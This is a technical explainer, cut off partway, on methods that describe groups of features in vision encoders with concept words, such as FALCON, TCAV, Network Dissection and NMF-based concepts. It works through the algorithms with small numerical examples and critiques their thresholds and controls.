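# Explaining groups of features in vision encoders with concept words

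## Vision encoders, concept vectors and features with several meanings

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Other software then uses that list instead of the pixels. For example, a classifier can use it to predict whether a photograph shows a dog, and a search tool can compare two lists to measure how similar two photographs are. Some encoders are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Others are transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them. Both kinds turn each image into one vector h of fixed length, and the space of these vectors is the encoder's representation space. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network often used in this field, produces 512 numbers per image.

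One coordinate of h is a feature (papers also call it a neuron, a unit or a channel). Features acquire their meanings during training, without anyone assigning them. To find out what feature 10 responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of probe images through the encoder and look at the ones on which feature 10 is highest. Sometimes these images are enough to tell. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a ResNet-18 feature whose top images show komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat. The paper's method, FALCON, labelled the feature "shaggy, coat, komondor, corded".

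Most features are hard to interpret on their own. In the encoders that Kalibhat and colleagues examined, single features could explain less than 20% of the representation space, and many of the remaining features were active on pictures with nothing visible in common. Methods that explain groups of features therefore treat several features as one unit and describe that unit with a few concept words. They draw on earlier attempts to name the parts of a vision network, and on CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text.

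### Three ways to train an encoder

Supervised training uses images that people have labelled. ImageNet, the standard collection, holds about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts the right category. Self-supervised training uses no labels and creates a task from the images themselves. Early versions had a network restore the colours of a grey photograph or put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. SimCLR, MoCo and DINO, the self-supervised encoders that recur in work on feature groups, instead learn to give similar vectors to differently cropped or recoloured copies of the same photograph.

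Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and used them to jointly train two encoders, one for images and one for text, together called CLIP. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, so image and text vectors have the same number of dimensions and are directly comparable.

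The comparison is by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, and a photograph of a komondor had the vector (3, 4). If the caption "a shaggy dog" were at (4, 3), its cosine with the photograph would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For "a snowy field" at (0, 5), the cosine would be 20 / 25 = 0.80, and for "a red car" at (4, −3), it would be (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine, so doubling the first caption's vector to (8, 6) would still give 0.96.

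CLIP's training takes a batch of image-text pairs and raises the cosine of every true pair while lowering the cosine of every wrong pairing. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contains over a billion wrong pairings. Training divides the cosines by a "temperature", which starts at 0.07 and is adjusted during training, and turns the results into probabilities. For the three invented captions, this gives the shaggy dog about 91%, the snowy field about 9% and the car practically nothing. If the shaggy dog is the true caption, the next training step raises the 91%. The calculation runs in both directions, picking a caption for each image and an image for each caption.

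The resulting encoder can sort pictures into categories that were not labels in its training, because it needs only a written name for each category. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs on which that network was trained. CLIP is useful for labelling features because it can find captions for any set of images, including images that activate a feature in a different encoder. But it matches images to text by comparing whole vectors, so a single coordinate of a CLIP vector has no caption of its own.

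### Heatmaps

Before methods explained features in words, they commonly used heatmaps, which colour the regions of a picture that raised some output of the network. FALCON later borrowed the version introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). In a convolutional layer, each channel k holds a grid of values, its activation map A_k, with one cell per region of the picture. Grad-CAM computes how fast a chosen score, such as the one for "tiger cat", would rise if the value in each cell rose. It averages these gradients over the cells of a map to get one weight per channel, α_k, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k). On the older networks AlexNet and VGG, the heatmap is a coarse 14 × 14 grid. The score can be any differentiable quantity, so the same method can draw a heatmap for a single feature. However, the heatmap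 shows only a location. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that it can highlight the cat but leave unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, and Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of heatmaps in general in *α-TCAV*. For example, a bright patch on the back of a komondor, a dog with a white corded coat, could mean that the feature responds to fur, whiteness, cords or dogs.

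### Matching channels to annotated concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, attached words to channels by measuring overlap. They assembled Broden, a set of images in which annotations mark, mostly pixel by pixel, 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each channel they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole set. The regions above the threshold form a mask M, which they compared with the annotated region L for each concept:

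IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

with both areas summed over the images. If a channel's masks cover 300 pixels, the annotations for "dog" cover 500, and 200 of those pixels coincide, the union is 600 and the score is 0.33. A channel counted as a detector for a concept above 0.04, and took the name of its best-scoring concept.

That is a lenient standard, so it matters whether people find the labels accurate. Among the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer for which people could agree on a meaning, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Part of the gap arises because the method can only assign words that are in Broden, so a channel that responds cleanly to something the annotators never marked gets a poor score.

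An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on whether single features are worth naming. They randomly rotated the space of that layer's 256 channels, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation would classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So training had aligned many of the original coordinates with things people have words for.

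The same measurements also differed between training methods. Self-supervised networks of the time had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and the one trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors.

### Combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, doubted that the best-looking channels were typical. They argued that a layer has a few hundred filters (their word for channels), but a network that interprets complex scenes may need far more concepts than that, so at least some concepts must be spread over several filters. To test this, they used Broden again. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter so that the weighted sum of the thresholded activation maps marked out the concept's region as well as possible. They then compared the result with that of the single best filter on held-out images. In a second task, the combination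 only had to tell whether the concept was somewhere in the picture.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did as well as or better than the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts when marking regions, and for 88.1% when detecting presence. For colours, the gains reached a factor of four. Some advantage is expected, since a single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero. A combination can therefore do worse only through trouble in training, which seems to explain the exceptions. Of the 133 concepts on which it did worse at detection in that layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. More tellingly, detection stopped improving at around 15 of the 256 filters for scenes, and by about 50 for most other kinds of concept.

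A single filter can also respond to several concepts. Filter 66 in that layer is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts in the region task.

Fong and Vedaldi then treated each concept's list of weights as a vector, or direction in the network's space, and compared concepts by cosine similarity. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the vectors came from the region task, and "muzzle" and "paw" when they came from the presence task. They also found that combinations improved region scores five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, compared with two- to fourfold in supervised ones. This suggests that concepts are more spread out in networks trained without labels, the kind FALCON mainly studies.

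### Concept activation vectors

Net2Vec needs annotations for every concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses example images instead. To study "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of comparison images, usually random ones. The network turns both sets into activation vectors at a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns to separate them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped images.

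The accuracy of the classifier indicates whether the layer encodes the concept at all. Whether the network uses the concept for a decision is a separate matter, and the method for settling it is called TCAV, for Testing with CAVs. Write f(x) for the activations of image x at the layer, g_k for the rest of the network, which maps those activations to the score of class k, and v for the CAV scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

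S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g_k(f(x) + εv) − g_k(f(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(f(x)) · v

In words: nudge the activations a little in the "striped" direction and see whether the score for "zebra" goes up or down. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it goes up:

TCAV = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

A layer with two features is enough to work one through. Schnoor and colleagues list a simpler recipe for the CAV, the mean of the concept activations minus the mean of the others, which keeps the arithmetic short. If the striped images average (4, 5) and the comparison images (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Now take five zebra photographs with these gradients:

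| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. Photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. A score near 1 means the concept pushes most images towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes most of them away, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

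Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new comparison images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. The CAV also varies with the comparison images, which Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) analyze in detail in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. In two widely used classifiers, the concepts that passed the t-test included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines, and "female" for aprons, although "female" was not a training label.

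The best evidence that TCAV scores reflect what a network relies on comes from networks whose reliance could be checked separately. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image. The caption was always right for some networks and often wrong for others. Testing each network on pictures without captions showed how far it had relied on the text, and the TCAV scores followed those results closely. Heatmaps did badly. Fifty people who looked at maps from two methods (neither of them Grad-CAM) identified the more important cue 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test is small, with three classes, but it compares words and heatmaps on the same networks.

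### Features with several meanings

Unlike filter 66, whose theme is farm animals, many features have no theme. In a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, Kalibhat and colleagues found that feature 1927 is highly active on rockets and morel mushrooms. Feature 763 is active on fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals. Such features are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label describes them accurately. They also seem to become more common towards the end of a network, where an encoder produces its output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the share of polysemantic features grows with depth.

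That work also supplied the leading explanation. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. This is superposition. (The literature on it uses "feature" for the stored concept and "neuron" for the coordinate.) *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a small example with three colours in two dimensions:

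- red at (1, 0)
- green at (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue at (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product with a colour's direction gives a reading of how much of that colour is present. If only red is present, the readings are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and setting negative numbers to zero recovers the correct amounts exactly. If red and green are both present, the vectors add up to (1/2, √3/2), and the readings for red and green fall to 1/2 each. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. So the arrangement works as long as few concepts occur at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call the disturbance between overlapping directions interference, and much of the theory they survey concerns how wide a layer must be for the concepts to remain readable despite it.

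The same three colours show why labelling a single coordinate works poorly. The first coordinate is −1/2 for both green and blue, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. The second is about 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue, so the two coordinates together identify the colour. The DINO features behave similarly. Images on which features 763 and 1927 are both high show morel mushrooms, and no longer include the rockets and corals. FALCON therefore explains groups of features that are active on the same images, rather than single features.

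Polysemantic features can also arise without superposition. Two concepts can have directions at right angles and still produce polysemantic coordinates if those directions are not aligned with the axes. If one concept lies at (1, 1) and another at (1, −1), the first coordinate responds equally to both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap of directions rather than by the behaviour of single neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that discusses language models, still classes superposition as a hypothesis. The distinction matters less for labelling, because under either account the concept lies along a direction that involves several coordinates, and a method that reads them one by one will miss it.

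The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* limits this argument. Single coordinates lined up with nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures did, so there is no reason to expect an arbitrary group of features to be more meaningful than its members, and groups must be chosen carefully. Another remedy is to change the network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work by Hesse and colleagues from 2025 that splits a polysemantic channel into several channels with one concept each. The method relies on the fact that the channel's different meanings come from different patterns in the preceding layers.

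CAVs are already directions across many features, and they have names because the user who collected the striped pictures knows what they have in common. But if a classifier relies on a concept that no one has thought to collect pictures of, TCAV cannot detect it, much as *Network Dissection* cannot find a concept missing from Broden. Kim and colleagues left finding concepts automatically to future work. Later methods use an algorithm to pick out groups of features, or learn a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, as sparse autoencoders do. Directions found this way have no user-collected example pictures and no names, so a person or another model still has to name them.

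## Grouping features that are active on the same images

FALCON forms groups without annotations or example pictures. The algorithm lists the features that are unusually high on each probe image, then groups images with the same list. Kalibhat and colleagues ran it on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, mainly with ResNet-50 encoders, which produce 2,048 features per image. They argue that the groups explain much more of an encoder than single features do. This conclusion depends heavily on the algorithm's thresholds and on what counts as explained.

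### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Scale each image's representation to length 1, so that the squares of its coordinates add up to 1.
2. Find the features whose value exceeds a threshold α.
3. File the image under that exact set of features.
4. Discard every set that has 10 images or fewer.
5. For each remaining set, take the CLIP vectors of its images and average the cosine similarities between them. Keep the set if the average exceeds a second threshold, γ.

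Kalibhat and colleagues call the surviving sets interpretable feature groups, although no person has looked at the images at this point.

For example, suppose an encoder has four features, A to D. Let α be 0.4, and require two images per set instead of 11:

| Image | A | B | C | D | Features above 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Morel | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A, B |
| 2. Morel | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | A, B |
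| 3. Morel | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| 4. Coral reef | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A, C |
| 5. Rocket | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | B |
| 6. Beach umbrella | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | A, C |

The sets {A, B} and {A, C} have two images each, and the other two sets are discarded. The published pseudocode includes each image's similarity to itself, so if the CLIP cosine between images 1 and 2 is 0.9, the average for {A, B} is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95. If the reef and the umbrella have a cosine of 0.4, the average for {A, C} is 0.70. With γ at 0.8, only {A, B} is kept.

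Including the self-similarities slightly favours small sets. Eleven images with cosines of 0.5 between them would average 0.55, while a hundred such images would average 0.505.

Image 3 shows a drawback of grouping images by their exact set of active features. It is a morel, and both A and B are high on it, but it goes into a different set because C is also above the threshold. The algorithm would miss a concept whose 15 photographs were split evenly over three such sets. Kalibhat and colleagues illustrate their pairs with images that "jointly activate" both features, which would include image 3, so the illustrated groups may differ from the ones the algorithm counts.

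The search takes very little compute. 2,048 features can form over two million pairs and vastly more larger sets, but each image adds at most one set to the list, so one pass through the images finds every set on it. With 50,000 images, at most 4,545 sets can have 11 or more images each.

Each image belongs to one set, but a feature can belong to many, as A does by appearing in three sets in the table. This lets the method handle features with several meanings. Kalibhat and colleagues found that DINO's feature 763 picks out morels when combined with feature 1927 and coral reefs when combined with feature 1007. The second feature determines which meaning of 763 applies, much as a neighbouring word determines whether "bank" means a riverside or a lender. Every image in a pair's set is also in the sets of both its members, so feature 763 must be high on some morels too, even though fly agarics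 and corals stand out among its own images.

### Where the threshold lies

The threshold differs between encoders. Kalibhat and colleagues set it at

α = mean(H) + 16 × std(H)

where H is the table of all representations, with one row per probe image and one column per feature. They then counted the features that exceed α on more than 10 images. The table below has their figures for seven ResNet-50 encoders, including three more self-supervised ones (BYOL, SimSiam and SwAV). The feature counts and the last column follow from their numbers.

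| Training method | α | Features that pass | Interpretable groups | 1/α² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 0.27 | 0.68% (about 14) | 91 | 13.7 |
| SwAV | 0.31 | 6.00% (123) | 182 | 10.4 |
| SimSiam | 0.32 | 8.00% (164) | 249 | 9.8 |
| DINO | 0.14 | 16.66% (341) | not given | 51.0 |
| MoCo | 0.34 | 17.70% (362) | 271 | 8.7 |
| SimCLR | 0.34 | 21.92% (449) | 293 | 8.7 |
| BYOL | 0.24 | 25.63% (525) | 281 | 17.4 |

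The last column limits how many features can pass on a single image. Suppose k features exceed α. Their squares add up to more than kα², but the squares of all 2,048 features add up to only 1, so

kα² < 1, and therefore k < 1/α²

An image can have at most eight features above α at SimCLR's threshold and about 51 at DINO's. The groups found across the six self-supervised encoders had between one and nine features, and a large share had only one or two. A single feature counts as a group if it has enough images, so the totals of 91 to 293 groups seem to include single features.

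Scaling to length 1 also limits α. The average squared entry of H must be 1/2,048, so mean² + std² = 1/2,048, and α, the mean plus 16 standard deviations, can't exceed √(257/2,048), or about 0.354. SimCLR and MoCo are close to this ceiling, which happens when most entries are near zero and a few are large. DINO's α of 0.14 implies a mean of about 0.021 and a standard deviation of about 0.0075, so its activity is spread much more evenly. The threshold is about seven times the mean value for DINO and about 45 times for SimCLR. The percentages are therefore hard to compare between encoders, even though the same formula produced every threshold.

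### Whether groups explain more

The claim that single features explain less than 20% of the representation space appears to come from the third column of the table, but SimCLR and BYOL are above 20% in that column. More importantly, the column measures how many features are strongly active on enough images, and a strongly active feature can still be unclear. For example, Kalibhat and colleagues present features 763 and 1927 as passing the threshold but making no sense alone.

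FALCON also makes the opposite error and misses features with a clear meaning. Each neuron in the output layer of an ImageNet classifier stands for a known category, so its correct explanation is known. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) reports a test of FALCON's official code on the first 100 of these neurons in a ResNet-50. FALCON explained 11, while the paper's own method explained 99. The thresholds probably account for much of the gap. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual explanations of neurons, reports that FALCON's original settings leave fewer than 50 explainable neurons.

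*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that an arbitrarily high threshold gives only a partial view of what a neuron recognises. A feature may have another meaning at moderate activations, which a cutoff 16 standard deviations above the mean would hide.

If 20% is the wrong baseline, it is unclear whether groups still cover more. At an unchanged threshold, they can't add any new features. Every feature in a group exceeds α on all of the group's images, and each group has more than 10 images, so every feature in a group has already passed the test for single features. With α at 0.27, the supervised encoder's 91 groups would all have to be combinations of the same 14 or so features. This is possible, since 14 features form exactly 91 pairs, but many combinations would each need at least 11 photographs. It seems more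 likely that the group counts used a lower threshold. Kalibhat and colleagues say that a less strict α can be used for groups, but they don't give the value behind these counts, or any value for γ. If the threshold was lower, the fair comparison is with single features at the same threshold, which they don't report.

They also do not report coverage, such as the share of features or images that appear in at least one interpretable group. Their counts do imply a minimum for images. Each image belongs to only one group and each group has at least 11 images, so SimCLR's 293 groups contain at least 3,223 images, or 6.4% of the validation set. The minimum for the supervised encoder is 2%. The actual shares may be far higher.

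The DINO example does support a more modest claim, that features that are confusing alone can become clear in combination. But almost any extra condition might have this effect. Suppose a feature is high on 20 rockets and 20 morels, with a CLIP cosine of 0.9 between images of the same kind and 0.5 between a rocket and a morel. The average over all pairs of different images is about 0.69. Discarding half the images at random would leave that average unchanged in expectation. But adding a second feature that is high on woodland might keep 18 morels and 2 rockets, raising the average to 0.82, even if the second feature has nothing to do with morels. In the DINO example, Kalibhat and colleagues used the same α for single features and pairs to make the comparison fair, but a pair still has the advantage of a narrower set, because its images are always a subset of each feature's images.

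A good control would be to combine features at random, keep the combinations with enough images, and check how often they pass γ. A second would be to keep only the images that activate each single feature most strongly, using as many images as the pair has. Kalibhat and colleagues report neither control. They do chart how many of the groups they found were interpretable, and they note that the interpretable groups have more similar images, but those groups were selected using γ for having similar images.

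*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a random baseline of this kind. It compares neurons that have a matching partner in another model with neurons drawn at random from the rest, 100 at a time. A vision-language model receives the 20 images that activate a neuron most, along with heatmaps, and judges whether the neuron responds to one visual feature or several unrelated ones. The same test could compare FALCON's groups with random conjunctions.

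A further problem is that FALCON uses CLIP twice, first to select interpretable groups and later to find captions for their images. Images that CLIP places close together tend to get similar captions from CLIP, so the words for a group are consistent partly because of the filter. If an encoder groups images by a subtle texture that CLIP does not detect, step 5 removes the group before anyone can try to name it. Kalibhat and colleagues mention LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, as another option for this step. With LPIPS, the groups and the words would at least be chosen using different models.

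### Clustering features by where they fire

Other methods compare the features directly and sort them into clusters. In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) assume that features belonging to one concept should react to the same place in an image. They cut each image into a grid of patches and run each patch separately through the network, up to the last convolutional layer. For each feature, they record the row and column of the patch that activated it most.

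Suppose feature 1 peaks at row 2, column 3 in the first image and at row 1, column 1 in the second. Its description begins (2, 3, 1, 1), which is close to (2, 3, 1, 2) and far from (4, 1, 3, 3). In their main experiment, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used 512 pictures of cats and dogs and recorded the row and column of each feature's top five patches in each picture, which gives 512 × 5 × 2 = 5,120 numbers per feature. They then grouped the features with k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of k cluster centres. They chose k at the point where adding more clusters stopped helping much, which gave 9 clusters for a VGG16 network and 11 for a ResNet-18. They call the clusters Maximal Activation Groups.

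K-means puts every feature in exactly one cluster. A feature that responds to both eyes and paws gets a description that mixes their positions, and is assigned to the cluster nearest to that mixture. Features that peak in the same place can also differ in meaning. For example, a feature for fur colour and a feature for ear shape can both peak at the ear. Every feature has a strongest patch in every image, even if it barely responds there, so part of each description may be noise. Small patches gave tighter clusters but failed to capture recognisable structures, while large patches gave looser clusters.

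Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues showed 24 people highlighted images for six clusters from each network and asked which of 13 animal parts the highlights covered. For each cluster, one or two parts received most of the votes, usually the eyes or muzzle. However, the highlighted parts could depend on the animal. One VGG16 cluster highlighted the eyes of cats but the muzzle and paws of dogs, and another highlighted the ears of cats but the muzzle and eyes of dogs.

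A test with annotated bird parts was less encouraging. In the 100 images that activated each cluster most, the two most common parts together made up only about 21% of the highlighted regions in VGG16 and 19% in ResNet-18. About a quarter of the regions were background. If the rest had been spread evenly over the 15 annotated parts, any two parts would have made up about 10%. The clusters therefore focus somewhat on particular parts, but few would be specific enough to label with a single part such as "beak".

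### Clustering features by correlation

A different measure of similarity asks whether two features rise and fall together over the whole image collection. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute the correlation ρ between the activation maps of filters i and j and add 1 so that the result is never negative:

s_ij = ρ_ij + 1

They then use spectral clustering, which treats filters as points joined by links of strength s_ij and looks for a division that cuts as little of the total strength as possible. For groups A_1 to A_K, the quantity to minimise is

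½ Σ_k (links from A_k to other groups) / (all links from A_k)

In an example with four filters, P and Q have a correlation of 0.8, R and S also have 0.8, and all other pairs have 0. The link strength is then 1.8 for correlated pairs, 1 for uncorrelated pairs, and 2 for each filter with itself. If the filters are divided into {P, Q} and {R, S}, links to the other group make up 4 of each group's total link strength of 11.6, or 34%. Dividing them into {P, R} and {Q, S} raises this to 5.6 of 11.6, or 48%, so the algorithm favors the first division.

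Shen and colleagues use the clustering to change a network during training rather than to explain an existing one. They alternate between regrouping the filters and adjusting the weights so that filters in a group become more alike and the groups become more distinct. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) apply the same clustering to concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named attributes and then classify the image from those attributes alone. They average each activation map to one number per image before correlating, so their correlations reflect which images activate a filter but not where in the image it is active.

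In both cases the groups are disjoint, and correlation over all images handles mixed features badly. For example, 100 photographs might include 5 morels, 5 reefs and 5 rockets. One feature is on for the morels and reefs, another for the morels and rockets, and both are otherwise off. Both are on for every morel, but their correlation across all 100 photographs is only 0.44. The result of spectral clustering depends on both this correlation and each feature's links to other reef or rocket features. Each feature can go in only one group, so its other meaning is lost. FALCON's exact sets would separate the morels from the reefs.

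Huang and colleagues measure how well the groups line up with annotated concepts, which FALCON does not. To compute their group coherence score, they assign each group the concept that its filters correlate with most on average. They then divide each filter's correlation with that concept by its highest correlation with any concept. If a group's concept is "red wing", a filter whose highest correlation is 0.6, with red wings, scores 1, and a filter that correlates 0.3 with red wings but 0.5 with long beaks scores 0.6. Concept coverage measures how many of the filters relevant to a concept, such as red wings, are in the main group for that concept.

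On a ResNet-18 trained on bird photographs, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.61 for coherence and 0.41 for coverage. So even though the model was trained with annotated attributes, well over half of a typical concept's filters were outside its main group. Adding a training term similar to the one from Shen and colleagues raised coherence to 0.86 but coverage only to 0.44, and attribute prediction accuracy hardly changed.

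In the model with the added term, increasing the number of groups from 8 to 64 raised coherence from 0.94 to 0.99 but lowered coverage from 0.51 to 0.15. Small groups are pure but contain only a fragment of each concept. Each figure comes from a single training run. Coherence is also a ratio, so a filter with equally weak correlations to every concept would still score close to 1. The trade-off is probably general. It also applies to FALCON, where a stricter match between images gives cleaner groups but splits concepts into more pieces.

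### Splitting each feature into its meanings first

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) divide a mixed feature's example images before grouping, so that the feature isn't forced into one group. They work with one class of a trained classifier at a time, such as "great white shark". They cut the images that the network assigns to that class into patches of three sizes, about 2,500 in total, and represent each neuron by the 50 patches that activate it most.

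Cao and colleagues start from the output neuron for the class and look for the 16 neurons in the preceding layer that matter most to it. Ideally, they would choose the set whose removal most changes the output neuron's top 50 patches. But a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible sets of 16, so they rank the neurons with integrated gradients instead. This technique raises the activations from zero to their actual values in small steps, then multiplies each neuron's average gradient over those steps by its actual activation. For y = x² at x = 3, the average gradient is 3, and 3 × 3 = 9 is the full change in y. Using only the end-point gradient of 6 would give 18. They keep the 16 neurons with the largest scores, then repeat the procedure for each of those, layer by layer.

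To check this selection against chance, they compared the chosen neurons for 50 target neurons per layer with 100 random sets of the same size, using three set sizes. In every layer they tested, removing the chosen neurons replaced more of the target's top patches on average than removing random sets. The few random sets that replaced more did so by a negligible margin. The selection also changed little when they used anywhere from 30 to 190 patches instead of 50, with at least 14 of the 16 selected neurons staying the same on average.

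To group the neurons, Cao and colleagues first cluster each neuron's 50 patches by the activations the patches produce across the layer, so a neuron with two meanings gets two piles of patches. They then average the patches in each pile and cluster the piles from all the selected neurons together. Two neurons join the same group if each has a pile in the same cluster.

Cao and colleagues did not study the DINO features, but these features can illustrate the method. Feature 763 would have a mushroom pile and a coral pile, feature 1927 a mushroom pile and a rocket pile, and feature 1007 a coral pile. Clustering the piles would produce a mushroom group with 763 and 1927, a coral group with 763 and 1007, and a rocket group with 1927 alone. A feature with two meanings therefore belongs to two groups, as in FALCON, and contributes only the relevant patches to each. Unlike FALCON, this method can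 group two features that are never high on the same image, as long as the layer as a whole represents their patches similarly.

The published algorithm always splits each neuron into at least two piles, even if the neuron has a single clear meaning. The second stage can repair this if the parts end up in the same cluster. The comparison with random sets tested how neurons were selected, not how they were grouped. To test the groups, Cao and colleagues mainly mask them in particular classes and observe how the prediction changes.

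NeurFlow's groups are also specific to a class, and the method has to start from a classifier's output neuron. FALCON's algorithm needs only the final vectors, so it can run on a self-supervised encoder trained without classes. This should also make it easier to adapt to transformers than the other three methods, whose published versions were built for convolutional networks. The threshold α would need checking, though, because for an encoder with 768 final features, a common size for transformers, the same formula could set it as high as 0.58, and then no image could have more than two features above it.

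Recent work also groups units other than an encoder's own features. *NeuronEye* (2026) groups sparse latents inside a vision-language model into concept-level clusters. Sparse latents are learned units that are each active on few inputs. When a user asks a question about an image, the method selects the clusters relevant to the question and raises their activations.

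## Learned directions and subspaces as groups

FALCON either puts a feature in a group or leaves it out. Many other methods give every feature a weight instead, which makes the group a direction in representation space, like a CAV. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders find such directions without example images from a user. Some newer methods combine several directions into a subspace to cover a concept that varies in appearance.

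### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Suppose a table A has one row per image crop and one column per feature. Factorisation approximates it by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ UW

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) searches for non-negative matrices U and W that minimise the squared error ‖A − UW‖². Each row of W is a concept vector with one weight per feature. Each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains.

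Take three features that behave like the DINO features from the FALCON example. Feature 1 responds to both morels and corals, feature 2 only to morels, and feature 3 only to corals.

| Crop | Features 1, 2, 3 (row of A) | Amounts of the two concepts (row of U) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morel | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Coral | 3, 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Some of each | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Mostly coral | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

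The rows of W are (1, 1, 0) for morels and (1, 0, 1) for corals. The last crop, for example, is 1 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 1) = (3, 1, 2). Feature 1 has a nonzero weight in both concepts, and a crop can contain both concepts. With a low enough threshold, FALCON would assign the last two crops to a separate set containing all three features.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which applies this to one class of images at a time. Each location in the last convolutional layer is a row of A, so an image with a 7 × 7 grid supplies 49 rows. "Invertible" means that ICE can multiply U and W back together, feed the result to the rest of the network and check whether the prediction stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with k-means clustering and with principal component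 analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. PCA preserved the predictions best, followed closely by NMF, and clustering preserved them least.

Each of 157 participants then saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts, each shown as a row of example images. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
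| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

So the method that best preserved the network's predictions produced the least recognisable concepts. NMF's concepts were clearly more recognisable than PCA's on all three networks, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. Participants also described each concept in one or two words. On the two ImageNet networks, their agreement on the words was about the same for every method, so recognising a concept evidently doesn't guarantee agreement on its name.

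*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds the rows of A from random crops of the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly. For the class "chain saw", the resulting concepts seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. These names come from looking at the crops.

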